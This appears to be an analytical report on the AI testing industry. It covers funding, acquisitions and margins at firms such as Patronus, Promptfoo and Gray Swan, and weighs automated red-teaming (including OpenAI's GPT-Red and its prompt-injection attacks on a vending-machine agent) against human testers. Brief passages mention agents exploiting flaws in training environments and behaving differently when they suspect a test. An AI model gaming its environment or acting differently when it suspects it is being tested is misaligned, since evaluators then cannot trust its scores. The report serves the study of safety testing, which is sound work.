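Beacon announced in September 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs. Beacon is a "roll-up", which buys many small firms and runs them together. It usually buys profitable software companies with less than $20 million in annual recurring revenue, in fields such as campgrounds or youth sports, according to *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026). *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026) quotes a statement in which Haize's chief executive, Leonard Tang, gave his reason: "The Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI". He thought it was harder to make AI useful to the businesses where most people work.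 His reason concerns the choice of customers rather than margins, but founders rarely mention financial problems when they announce a sale.

General Catalyst led Haize's seed round and, according to Beacon, co-led the $225 million round that Beacon raised in June, three months before it bought Haize. General Catalyst could have introduced the two companies or encouraged the sale. It may also have had an interest in moving a struggling company into a healthier one, though no public evidence shows that Haize was struggling. Tang had a separate connection to Beacon, having already helped one of its companies, TrueBallot, with its ballot-counting operations. The shared investor is a good reason to ask who proposed the deal, but it doesn't show that anyone pushed Haize to raise its margin.

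Neither company disclosed the price. Tang's team is now Beacon's applied AI research group, and if Beacon stops selling to Haize's outside customers, the group will have no gross margin. It will still be under pressure to reuse its tests, because Beacon owns 45 software companies and Haize has between 11 and 50 people, according to Simplify. Even at the top of that range, there would be only about one person per company. According to a news item on the same profile, a booking system for campgrounds and a system for union elections can share AI software but not a definition of failure. A bad campsite suggestion annoys a family, while a bad ballot instruction could change an election result. If the group tests both systems in much the same way, the likely cause will be a staff shortage, which firms without venture investors also face.

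### Patronus AI

Patronus AI launched in September 2023 with software that helped companies find safety problems and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Around the end of 2025, VentureBeat reported that the company was adding RL environments for frontier labs and for businesses that build their own agents. Its chief executive, Anand Kannappan, said revenue had grown 15-fold that year, largely because of the environments.

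Patronus then raised $50 million in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) reports that one of its investors, Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital, described demand as "insatiable" and said revenue had grown 15-fold in the last year. The two statements probably describe the same growth, since two separate years at that rate would mean a 225-fold increase. Kannappan declined to give revenue in dollars, so the growth figure doesn't show how large the company is. Revenue could have grown from $200,000 to $3 million, or from $2 million to $30 million.

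Rebecca Qian, the chief technology officer, attributed the change to new training methods. She told VentureBeat that model developers had moved from training on worked examples to reinforcement learning, so that "Benchmarks have become environments." Solomon and Cahana (2026), in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do*, explain Notable's decision to invest again by arguing that a better underlying model improves every application built on it, which makes work on training more useful than work on evaluation.

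Neither account mentions margins, but the product could well have high ones, because Patronus trains its own models on how people and agents behave at work and uses them to generate new environments. Solomon and Cahana stress that no team of human annotators could match the scale and variety of these environments. This resembles the general case for software, and an investor who cared only about margins might have written a similar post.

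Patronus has moved towards the frontier labs, whereas the critics describe testing firms leaving the labs for ordinary companies. Solomon says virtually every major lab uses Patronus's environments. Marius Hobbhahn imagined a very similar case, in which an organization that sells evaluations to labs discovers that they will pay more for environments.

The move could still have narrowed Patronus's testing. Kannappan said the company was concentrating on problems whose answers it can check immediately, mostly in finance and software engineering, and that many other areas are very hard to verify. An automatic check can confirm that an agent has paid an invoice, but it's much less likely to reveal that the agent paid it correctly because it suspected a test. The failures that most need an in-depth evaluator are therefore not the easiest ones to sell environments for. But reinforcement learning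 depends on automatic scoring, so a firm with no investors would face the same limit if it sold the same product.

### Promptfoo, Dreadnode and Fiddler AI

Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free framework and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). The company never had a human-testing business to abandon. Sacra reports that Andreessen Horowitz led a $5 million round in July 2024 and Insight Partners led an $18.4 million round a year later, at a valuation of about $86 million. By the founders' account, customers drew the company into red-teaming. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo write that they quickly realized that security and safety tests were the biggest obstacle to launching AI products, especially at large companies.

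Promptfoo had only 23 people, but more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. If all of those roughly 125 companies had paid the $40,000 a year that the invented platform charges, Promptfoo would have earned about $5 million a year from them. The real figure could be much lower, because the free version includes up to 10,000 red-teaming probes a month, and some of those teams may never have paid.

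OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo said their main reasons for selling to OpenAI were access to resources and research, particularly research on models and the systems that run them. The companies did not disclose the terms (Kovacs, *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*).

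In November, CrowdStrike, a large security company, announced plans to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler AI. Dreadnode attacks AI systems before launch with more than 100 known methods and ranks the weaknesses it finds. Fiddler also tests agents before launch, but it specializes in tracing what they do afterwards and why. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the prices, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put them at $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. Both deals still needed standard approvals, and CrowdStrike expected to complete them in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

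These are modest results for venture investors. If the hypothetical fund in the first section had owned a tenth of Dreadnode, the sale would have brought it $9.5 million, slightly less than it expected from each of its nine mediocre investments. A tenth of Fiddler would have brought in $40 million, far short of the $210 million the fund needed from its one great success. Selling software evidently doesn't guarantee the growth that makes investors prefer software.

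CrowdStrike seems to have paid over four times as much for Fiddler, which monitors AI agents while they run, as for the company that tests them by attacking them before deployment. Fiddler may have had more revenue, but the price difference is also consistent with customers paying more for continuous protection than for tests.

Security companies have bought several similar firms. Sacra lists Check Point's purchase of Lakera, SentinelOne's agreement to buy Prompt Security, and a Cisco product based on Robust Intelligence's technology. Sacra thinks large security companies threaten independent testing firms mainly because customers can add AI testing to an existing contract without assessing a new supplier. A small testing company might therefore sell itself even if its product is excellent and its investors are patient.

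### Irregular and Alice

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is the clearest example of a firm that kept doing in-depth testing after raising venture money. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend protections. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, when it already had millions of dollars in revenue, and it has continued to evaluate models for labs.

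At $200,000 per person per year, $80 million would employ 80 testers for five years. Few testing firms funded by fees or grants could plan on that scale. But investors who put that much into a company with revenue in the millions must expect either a much larger market for lab evaluations or another product. They may also have been willing to wait. Irregular still does lab evaluations in its early years, so its investors have allowed it, but what happens if the lab market stays small will be more informative.

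Alice, formerly ActiveFence, started out helping online platforms find harmful content and later applied its knowledge of how people abuse those platforms to testing AI systems. It raised $140 million in August 2026, though its valuation is disputed. The size of the round suggests that investors will put large sums into AI safety and security. Gray Swan, which sells an automated attacker but also runs a network of more than 15,000 human testers, has raised $40 million. Neither round shows how much human testing the investors wanted to pay for.

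### How well evaluation software sells

Evaluation software often did not sell well in 2025, as one would expect it to have done if investors pushed testing firms towards it because it was a better business. The Information reported that year that Weave, the evaluation product of Weights & Biases, accounted for only 2% of the company's $50 million in annual recurring revenue, or about $1 million. Weights & Biases already had many customers who might need to evaluate a model, because developers use its software to track model training.

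Weave was fairly new at the time, and developers had free alternatives. Still, the figure helps explain why an evaluation company would look for something else to sell. A founder with the same sales problem and no outside investors would also have looked, perhaps more urgently.

General Analysis, which helps companies deploy AI agents safely, raised a $10 million seed round. Its co-founder Rez Havaei told Axios (2026) that the company aimed to reach $2 million in revenue over the next 12 to 18 months. Meeting that target would take 50 customers at the hypothetical platform's price, or ten of the hypothetical testing firm's engagements.

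HiddenLayer checks AI models for tampering, runs red-team exercises and watches live systems for attacks. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and reached the tens of millions of dollars. More than 50 new customers signed up for its platform in that time.

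Those numbers allow a rough estimate of what a customer pays. If recurring revenue rose from $2 million to $20 million, the lowest figures that fit the description, and 50 new customers supplied the whole increase, each would pay an average of $360,000 a year. At that price, a company would need about 310 customers, instead of about 2,800, to reach the $111 million in revenue that the invented platform needed for a $1 billion valuation. The estimate is uncertain because existing customers may have spent more, and one HiddenLayer customer, a frontier model developer with over 700 million weekly users, could account for a large share. Still, a testing company may not need thousands of small customers to satisfy its investors, so it may have less reason to give all its customers the same tests.

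HiddenLayer's growth is only partial evidence of demand for evaluation. The company doesn't report how much of its revenue comes from red-teaming, and it plans to spend the new money on protecting agents while they run and on a product for autonomous coding agents. By 2026 customers were clearly buying a lot of AI security, but it is still unclear whether they would have bought the tests separately.

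In June 2026, three months after it announced the Promptfoo deal, OpenAI (2026) told developers that it was winding down its own evaluation service, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Weak demand could explain that decision, but so could OpenAI no longer needing two tools for the same job.

### Telling the causes apart

Investor pressure, weak demand, better technology and an acquirer's plans could all have produced the changes in the table. An acquirer's plans are the easiest to recognize because they take effect after a sale. They explain why Promptfoo's engineers are working on Frontier and why Tang's team is building software for Beacon's companies, but not why Haize built a platform in 2025 or why Patronus began selling environments while it was independent. They also don't explain why founders agreed to sell, which could have been because of slow sales, impatient investors or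 a very good offer.

Technology and demand probably can't be separated as reasons for Patronus's change. Labs wanted environments because reinforcement learning had become an important way to improve agents. The Weave figure makes it plausible that weak demand for the older evaluation software also contributed. Patronus would have to publish revenue for each product, before and after the change, to show whether it moved because evaluation software was selling poorly or because environments were a better market.

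In its final year as an independent company, Haize took on work with high labour costs, which counts against the simple explanation that it was seeking higher margins. Pressure from investors to grow remains a possible explanation. Businesses may pay far more for a finished agent than for a test of one, and a company can accept a lower margin if its revenue grows quickly enough, as Mercor's investors have shown.

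Havaei, a founder of General Analysis, told Axios that the company would seek its next funding round once it reached $2 million in revenue. The report mentions no target for gross margin. A firm with a revenue target has a reason to accept whatever work brings in money soonest, whether that is a platform subscription or two months of consulting. This is only one founder's remark, but it suggests that a young firm may face pressure to grow well before it faces pressure to reach a software margin.

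None of the founders or investors quoted in these cases gives low margins as the reason for a change. That is weak evidence that margins didn't matter, because the founders and investors were writing for customers, future employees and the press. A chief executive is unlikely to say publicly that the company stopped doing careful tests because its board wanted higher margins. Board papers might show such pressure, and so might a record of profitable testing work that a firm turned down after a funding round, but no such evidence is public for any of the seven firms.

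### Missing firms and missing revenue

The seven firms are not a fair sample of the industry, because reporters write about companies that raise money or find a buyer. Suppose ten of 20 testing start-ups build software platforms and the other ten keep selling human testing. If five of the platform companies announce a sale or a large funding round, and only one of the others does, someone who follows the news will see six firms and conclude that about 83% of the industry turned to software, when only half did.

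Firms that closed quietly are missing too. Their absence would make ignoring investors look safer than it was if several had refused to productize, or make listening to them look safer if several had spent everything on a platform that nobody bought. Offers that founders turn down rarely become public either, although Goodfire's reported refusal of OpenAI is an exception. The number of deals is also small. Kovacs reports that SecurityWeek counted 426 security industry mergers in 2025, of which only 13 involved AI companies.

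Sale prices are hard to interpret without revenue figures. CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay $95 million for Dreadnode. If Dreadnode had $2 million in annual revenue, the price was almost 48 times revenue, which would suggest that CrowdStrike wanted the technology or the staff. If it had $20 million, the multiple was less than 5, which is ordinary for a software business. CrowdStrike will pay part of the price for both companies in stock, handed over gradually as conditions are met. Buyers often use such terms to keep employees from leaving, so the $95 million may include a good deal of pay for future work.

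Beacon could have paid more or less for Haize than the $100 million at which investors valued it in 2024. That valuation reflected what investors thought Haize might become, and they usually negotiate rights that make their shares worth more than the founders'.

### When a tester belongs to a lab

When a lab buys a testing firm, the testers can gain access to the lab's models and the people who train them. They can then see faults earlier and may get them fixed before a release. Webster and D'Angelo want to build their technology into OpenAI's models and the systems around them, which would have been very hard to do from outside the company. Access and follow-up are two of the five parts of evaluation depth, so an evaluation by an owned team may be deeper than the outside evaluation it replaces.

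But the team loses its independence. OpenAI divides its work with outside testers into independent evaluations of important risks, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on real tasks from their field. An in-house team can organize the expert sessions well. If it reviews OpenAI's methods, though, it is reviewing its employer, and the public will learn of a bad result only if OpenAI decides to publish it.

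In Promptfoo's case this loss is fairly small. Promptfoo mainly helped companies test applications, and OpenAI's announcement lists risks such as data leaks, tool misuse and agents that break company policy. Promptfoo was not one of the few outside groups that judge whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. The public would lose much more if OpenAI bought Irregular or Apollo Research.

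The more immediate conflict affects customers who use several companies' models. Promptfoo's tests can compare a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI now has a financial interest in the result. Sacra warns that customers may see the tool as biased and choose a neutral competitor, even if it still tests other companies' models well. The founders have promised to support a wide range of models, and in June OpenAI's guide still described Promptfoo as a portable tool that lets users choose the provider.

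Customers have some protection because the core software is open source, so they can read the code and run their own tests without sending prompts to the company. The attack generation and grading that Promptfoo pays for and meters are harder to check. A good check would be to run the same models through Promptfoo and an unrelated tool, and see whether OpenAI's models do better in one than in the other. The comparison would have to be repeated after major updates, because bias could enter through routine choices such as which attacks the engineers keep up to date.

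Sacra considers Promptfoo's large user base an advantage because it exposes the company to new kinds of failure sooner than its own researchers would find them. Some of those failures will involve other companies' models, so if paying customers' results reach OpenAI's staff, OpenAI could also learn of flaws in a rival's model before the rival does. A contract that keeps customers' results away from the teams that build OpenAI's models would reduce this risk, and a customer such as a bank would be wise to ask for one.

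Even a change of tools can interrupt testing. OpenAI's guide for moving from Evals to Promptfoo explains how to recreate each test by hand and warns that some scores may differ in the new system. A company that has tracked its chatbot for a year may see its score fall from, say, 92 to 88 after the move without knowing whether the chatbot changed or the new tool scores it differently. To find out, it would need to run both tools on the same version of the chatbot before the old tool closes.

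CrowdStrike looks like a more neutral owner because it is mainly a security company, but Dreadnode may still end up testing its owner's models. CrowdStrike introduced its own AI models, called SafeMind, in September 2026, and *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company expects the two purchases to strengthen them. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Dreadnode's findings will feed recommendations in another CrowdStrike product, Falcon Guardian. Every weakness Dreadnode finds for a customer could therefore become a reason to buy something else from CrowdStrike, and customers will have more trouble telling which of the recommendations are good.

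### When a tester trains the model

A testing firm can acquire a similar conflict without being sold if it trains the models it tests. Patronus says training in its environments has raised agents' task completion rates by 10% to 20%. As with Mercor's benchmark, the gain might be smaller on someone else's test. Suppose training raises the number of tasks an agent completes from 50 to 60 out of 100 when Patronus sets the tasks, but only from 50 to 52 on a bank's own work. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from familiarity with how Patronus writes tasks.

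Keeping some tasks out of training helps, but it may not be enough if the same software generates both the training and test tasks. For example, a simulated purchasing department might always approve a request within a minute. An agent could learn never to wait longer than that and pass an honest test on new simulated requests, but then fail in a real office when the manager is at lunch.

Qian argues that agents have a harder time exploiting loopholes when their environments keep changing, and she compares such exploits to students learning to cheat on a fixed test. She is probably right about loopholes in particular tasks, but a flaw in the generator that produces the environments would persist, since every new environment might share it.

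A firm that sells training also has a financial reason to prefer tests in which its training works, and its largest customers may be the labs whose models it is judging. It might hesitate to publish a finding that agents learn to cheat in simulated environments if its own environments could be to blame. These incentives don't make its tests wrong, and a firm that builds environments every day may know more than anyone about how agents exploit them, but someone else should make the final evaluation.

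This matters little to a lab that only wants a better agent, because the lab can test the agent on its own tasks. It matters more to a hospital or a regulator that sees only the published score. A firm that does both training and testing work could keep a separate testing team, never sell that team's tasks for training, and disclose which models it has helped to train. Haize had the same problem on a smaller scale when it built agents for its customers and then tested them itself. Its comparison with human experts on unseen examples was a sensible precaution, but it would have been more convincing if the customer had chosen the experts and the examples.

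## How far automation can replace skilled human testers

A testing firm could earn software margins without making its tests shallower if software did the testers' work as well as they do. As of late 2026, software does part of that work better than most people. It is strongest when someone has already defined the goal of an attack and a computer can check whether the attack succeeded. How far a firm can automate without losing depth therefore depends largely on how much of its testing fits that description.

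### The automated loop

An automated red-teaming system generates an attack, runs it against the target, grades the result, uses the grade to revise the attack, and repeats. Human testers do much the same, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats human red-teaming as one version of this loop.

Human testers and AI agents differ in when their attacks are graded. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions written for each. For people, evaluation usually comes after the attack, whereas agents receive it as feedback during the attack. Grading errors therefore do more damage with agents. If a person misjudges an answer, the report contains one wrong finding, but an automated attacker that earns a good grade by mistake will try the same thing again.

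GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained for its own use, shows where people are still involved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between the attacker and a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and a defender earns one when it resists and still completes its task. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, which hide instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

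OpenAI's staff decided what the attacker could alter, which outcomes counted as harm, and what made an attack invalid. Software then enforced those decisions repeatedly. Other systems automate more of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that organizes the whole process while a human operator focuses on strategic direction.

Computing replaces wages as the main cost because automated attackers make so many attempts. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. If each attempt costs $1, as it might when the target is an agent that performs a long task, the automated session costs about $470. That is roughly the cost of four hours of a tester's time at the invented firm's wage of $4,500 a week. Grading every attempt with another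 model costs extra.

Training an automated attacker costs far more. OpenAI used about as much computing to train GPT-Red as it did for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. *The case for AGI safety products* predicted that the people able to use such large computing budgets would be those already breaking the work into smaller tasks that software could do. But OpenAI is a lab with its own models and chips. Testing firms can't buy GPT-Red, and few could afford to train an equivalent.

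### People against software

Studies comparing human and automated attackers have produced very different results. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), from the data company Scale AI, found that people did much better. Dreadnode's study eight months later favoured automation. Nasr and colleagues then found people ahead again, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the research on its new attacker, reports that software did much better.

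| Study | Task | People's success | Automation's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, August 2024 | Get past four defences against harmful requests | Markedly higher than automation's | Six automated attacks, all behind |
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | Solve 30 security puzzles | 47.6% | 69.5%, including people who mixed both methods |
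| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Hijack an AI agent in 29 scenarios | 100% for the group, 75% for the best individual | 69% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hijack an agent that runs on GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% |

In the Scale AI study, expert red-teamers outperformed automated attacks partly because they could talk to a model over several turns, as an ordinary user can. Their successful attacks averaged more than five prompts each. Few automated attacks at the time could work over several turns. The study showed that defences designed for single messages failed in longer conversations, but it could not show that human testers would still do better once software could also hold a conversation.

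Dreadnode's figures come from 1,674 users of its free puzzle site, who made 214,271 attempts over 400 days. The site could verify every solution automatically. A case is one user working on one puzzle, and each percentage is the share of cases in which the user eventually solved it. Only 347 cases involved automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied on automation alone and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

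Users who automated their attacks mostly had to set up the automation themselves, so the study compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. Users who can write an attack script probably know more about security, and may also be more persistent. About 41% of all users never solved a puzzle. The results are good evidence that testers should use software, but weak evidence that a firm could replace its testers with software. Dreadnode sells automated testing, so it had a commercial interest in the results.

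Nasr and colleagues' 100% human success rate has a different weakness. More than 500 people entered their contest, and a scenario counted as a human success if anyone succeeded. This measure strongly favors large groups. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of success and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The automated search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, and the researchers expected several runs to do much better.

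The comparison with individuals is more relevant to a firm's hiring decisions. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 22, the software in 20, and the other two people in fewer. The best person's lead is too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since contestants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

Part of the gap between GPT-Red's 84% and the human testers' 13% comes from how OpenAI measured it. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, so the 13% describes typical human attacks from a contest in late 2025, not what the whole group achieved. GPT-Red could also try its attacks on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could query the target.

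Even so, the result is an advance, because GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios or goals. After practising on a simulation, it also defeated a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. People chose all three objectives, but GPT-Red worked out how to achieve them.

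Automation can have an even larger advantage on cost. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 security challenges, on which the best models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult tasks. Paying people to work through standard challenges of this kind by hand wastes their time.

### New attacks and new kinds of failure

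One tester can have a higher success rate than another but find fewer distinct faults. Suppose software succeeds in 400 of 1,000 attempts (40%) but exploits only two faults, while a person succeeds in 12 of 40 (30%) and exposes six. The client learns of three times as many faults from the person, despite the lower success rate.

Automated attackers have often struggled to produce attacks that are both varied and effective. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, written when GPT-4 was current, observed that they tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small model's average success on unfamiliar goals from about 21% to 38%, but its successful attacks were, on average, slightly less varied than before training. Rewarding variety helped in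 some cases but made training less stable and ruined some runs.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-Red and reduced it by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An early version discovered a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Another research team found the same class independently. Software can therefore find new ways to reach a goal.

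Finding a new goal is harder to automate than pursuing a given one. Outside testers discovered that GPT-4o imitated users' voices. An automated attacker instructed to extract private data would have received no reward for that discovery and might have discarded it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Automatic grading works much better for some harms than for others. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but it can't easily check whether a chatbot's advice would really help a novice make a pathogen, or whether a reply that looks harmless in English is an incitement in another country. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that automation broadens coverage but lacks the understanding of context and the ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world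 harms. It proposes dividing an audit into tasks that software does alone, tasks it helps people do, and tasks reserved for people.

Large companies still look for that human knowledge. In July 2026, Microsoft described an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts to help it find emerging risks (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). OpenAI, which published its work on GPT-Red that month, also said it would continue human and third-party red-teaming. Neither announcement shows how much the company will spend on human testers, so those budgets could still be shrinking.

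### Paying testers with prizes

Gray Swan, the testing company with both an automated attacker and a large human network, also holds down labour costs by running the Arena, an online platform where people compete to make AI systems break their rules. In October 2026 it opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

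The organizer of a prize contest sets the total prize money before it starts, so the prizes cost the same even if twice as many people enter. At the invented firm's wages, $300,000 would pay for about 67 tester-weeks. If 1,000 contestants spent 20 hours each, the same money would bring in 500 weeks of work, at an average of $15 an hour. Most contestants would earn nothing, and the organizer would have no control over which problems they worked on.

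Prizes can also make a labour-heavy service look like software in the accounts. Suppose sponsors pay a firm $500,000 to run a contest, of which $300,000 goes to the winners and $50,000 to computing and support. If the firm counts the whole payment as revenue, its gross margin is 30%. If accounting rules treat the firm as an agent that passes on the prize money, its revenue is $200,000 and its margin is 75%, the same as the invented platform's, even though the contestants do the same work.

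The public contests use models with their safeguards on. For more sensitive work, Gray Swan runs private arenas for frontier labs, sometimes using models without safeguards. These arenas admit only vetted testers who sign nondisclosure agreements, and such testers are much scarcer than contestants in general.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack frontier models has shrunk. The most successful contestant on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the tester has to configure the environment and plant the attack somewhere the agent will find it. The Arena's wider community has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said "it definitely would be shrinking" without considerable effort by the company.

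Gray Swan has responded by adding beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The company is in effect paying to train its own supply of testers, and a contest's prize fund does not include that cost.

Automation could make it harder to train new testers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that the way companies automate may limit opportunities to expand and strengthen the human workforce. For example, if software takes over the easy attacks, beginners may lose the work that prepares them for difficult ones. A firm might not notice the problem for several years, until its experienced testers left.

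Gray Swan can also reuse the attacks that its contests produce. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 Arena contests that supply attacks for its tests, and 78 reports on individual models. Some of its benchmarks cover 54 models. Gray Swan can therefore use one contestant's successful attack in many later tests while paying only for the computing. This might bring a firm closer to software margins even though it still relies on human skill.

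Collected attacks lose their value as models improve. When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none succeeded. GPT-Red's newly written attacks still worked almost 4% of the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that many would get through if an attacker made hundreds or thousands of attempts. A firm that stopped collecting attacks after the 2025 contest would have given GPT-5.6 a perfect score, so firms have to keep paying for new ones, either in prizes or in computing.

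A contest needs a scoring rule to pick a winner, so, like an automated attacker, it tends to miss problems that the rule doesn't cover. Contestants can be very inventive within the rules, but they have little reason to investigate a strange and worrying behaviour that earns no points.

### Running a test and building one

A difficult test can be cheap to run. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That is less than the hypothetical firm pays a tester for two hours.

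People had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If four people worked on it full-time at the invented firm's wages, the labour would have cost about $400,000. Twelve runs on GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each cost about $2,000, so building the test would have cost about 200 times as much as running it.

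Builders can spread the cost of a test over many models if the test lasts. At $400,000, a network that AISI used for 20 models would cost $20,000 per model. But two models solved the Zero Energy test the first time AISI tried them on it, and AISI can no longer use it to tell which of two stronger models is the better hacker. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". As models get better at passing tests, people have to build new tests more often, so automation can make one part of evaluation almost free while raising the cost of building tests.

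The result is also evidence that software can find weaknesses nobody planted, since Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A misconfiguration also gave them more access at the start than they should have had. However, people had still chosen the goal, and success was easy to recognize in that network.

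Software can already help build some tests. OpenAI made many of GPT-Red's scenarios by taking ordinary training tasks and letting the attacker alter one item, such as a search result. This method is efficient when suitable tasks exist, but it would not have produced a realistic, well-defended company network or the cases specialists wrote to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

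Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on a broader range of skilled work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts, and miss the most important findings, which would be serious faults in someone who designs tests for unknown risks.

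*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides indirect evidence, because its tasks included graphic design and planning research projects but not red-teaming. The scores are rising quickly. In October the leading models averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about a month. A testing firm that plans its hiring around what models can't do today may have to revise the plan within a year.

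### Checking the grader

Epoch's November study also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If one model writes the attacks and a similar model grades them, the grader might overrate attacks like those it would write and dismiss a more useful one from a person. A firm that used such a grader to compare its software with its testers could wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the testers.

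Graders make other mistakes too. Nasr and colleagues warn that the sort of input that fools the models under test can also fool models used as graders. They checked all their automated attacks by hand, and human judges settled disputed entries in their contest. When OpenAI reran the contest attacks on GPT-5.6, its software recorded one success that a person then found to be a grading error. Human review also roughly halved METR's estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do.

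Human testers don't have to read every result of an automated test. If software makes 10,000 attack attempts and flags 200 as successful, a tester who spends six minutes on each of those can check them all in 20 hours. Successful attacks that the software misses are harder to find. If it missed 50 among the other 9,800 attempts, a random sample of 200 of those attempts would contain only about one on average. Firms that automate grading therefore still need skilled testers, and need to give them time to review results the software didn't flag.

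### What automation does to the margin

Suppose testers in the invented $200,000 engagement spend 14 of their 24 tester-weeks writing, varying and repeating attacks, and the other ten planning, building and judging. If software takes over the 14 weeks, wages fall from $108,000 to $45,000. Suppose also that computing costs rise from $7,000 to $25,000, while outside experts still cost $15,000. The cost of revenue then falls from $130,000 to $85,000, and the gross margin rises from 35% to 57.5%.

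This is a large improvement, and the client may get a better test, because the software can make far more attempts than the testers. But to reach a software margin of 75% at the same price, the firm would have to save another $35,000, the cost of almost eight of the ten remaining tester-weeks. That would mean cutting the people who understand the client's fears, notice unexpected failures and check the grader.

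The firm also cannot count on keeping its 57.5% margin, because competitors can use the same models. If they drive the price down to $150,000, the margin falls to 43%. Labs with their own automated attackers might not pay outsiders for routine attacks. A firm could protect its margin by reusing the settings it builds across several clients, as Gray Swan does with its contest attacks. This would work only while the settings remain difficult and the clients share the same risks.

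On present evidence, firms should automate the search for ways to reach a known, checkable goal, variations on known attacks, and repeat tests after an update. They still need people to decide what would count as harm in a particular setting, recognize failures nobody had defined, build new kinds of tests, and check doubtful grades. It is unclear how long firms will need people to build new tests, because models' scores on Epoch's tasks are rising so fast.

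None of the studies so far has given people and software the same budget and compared how much each found. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions whether researchers can compare attack success rates as freely as they do, and a better trial would not rely on those rates. Three teams could each receive $200,000 and a month to examine the same unreleased system. One would use automation with as little human help as possible, another would work by hand, and the third would combine the two. The budget would have to cover wages, computing and building any tests.

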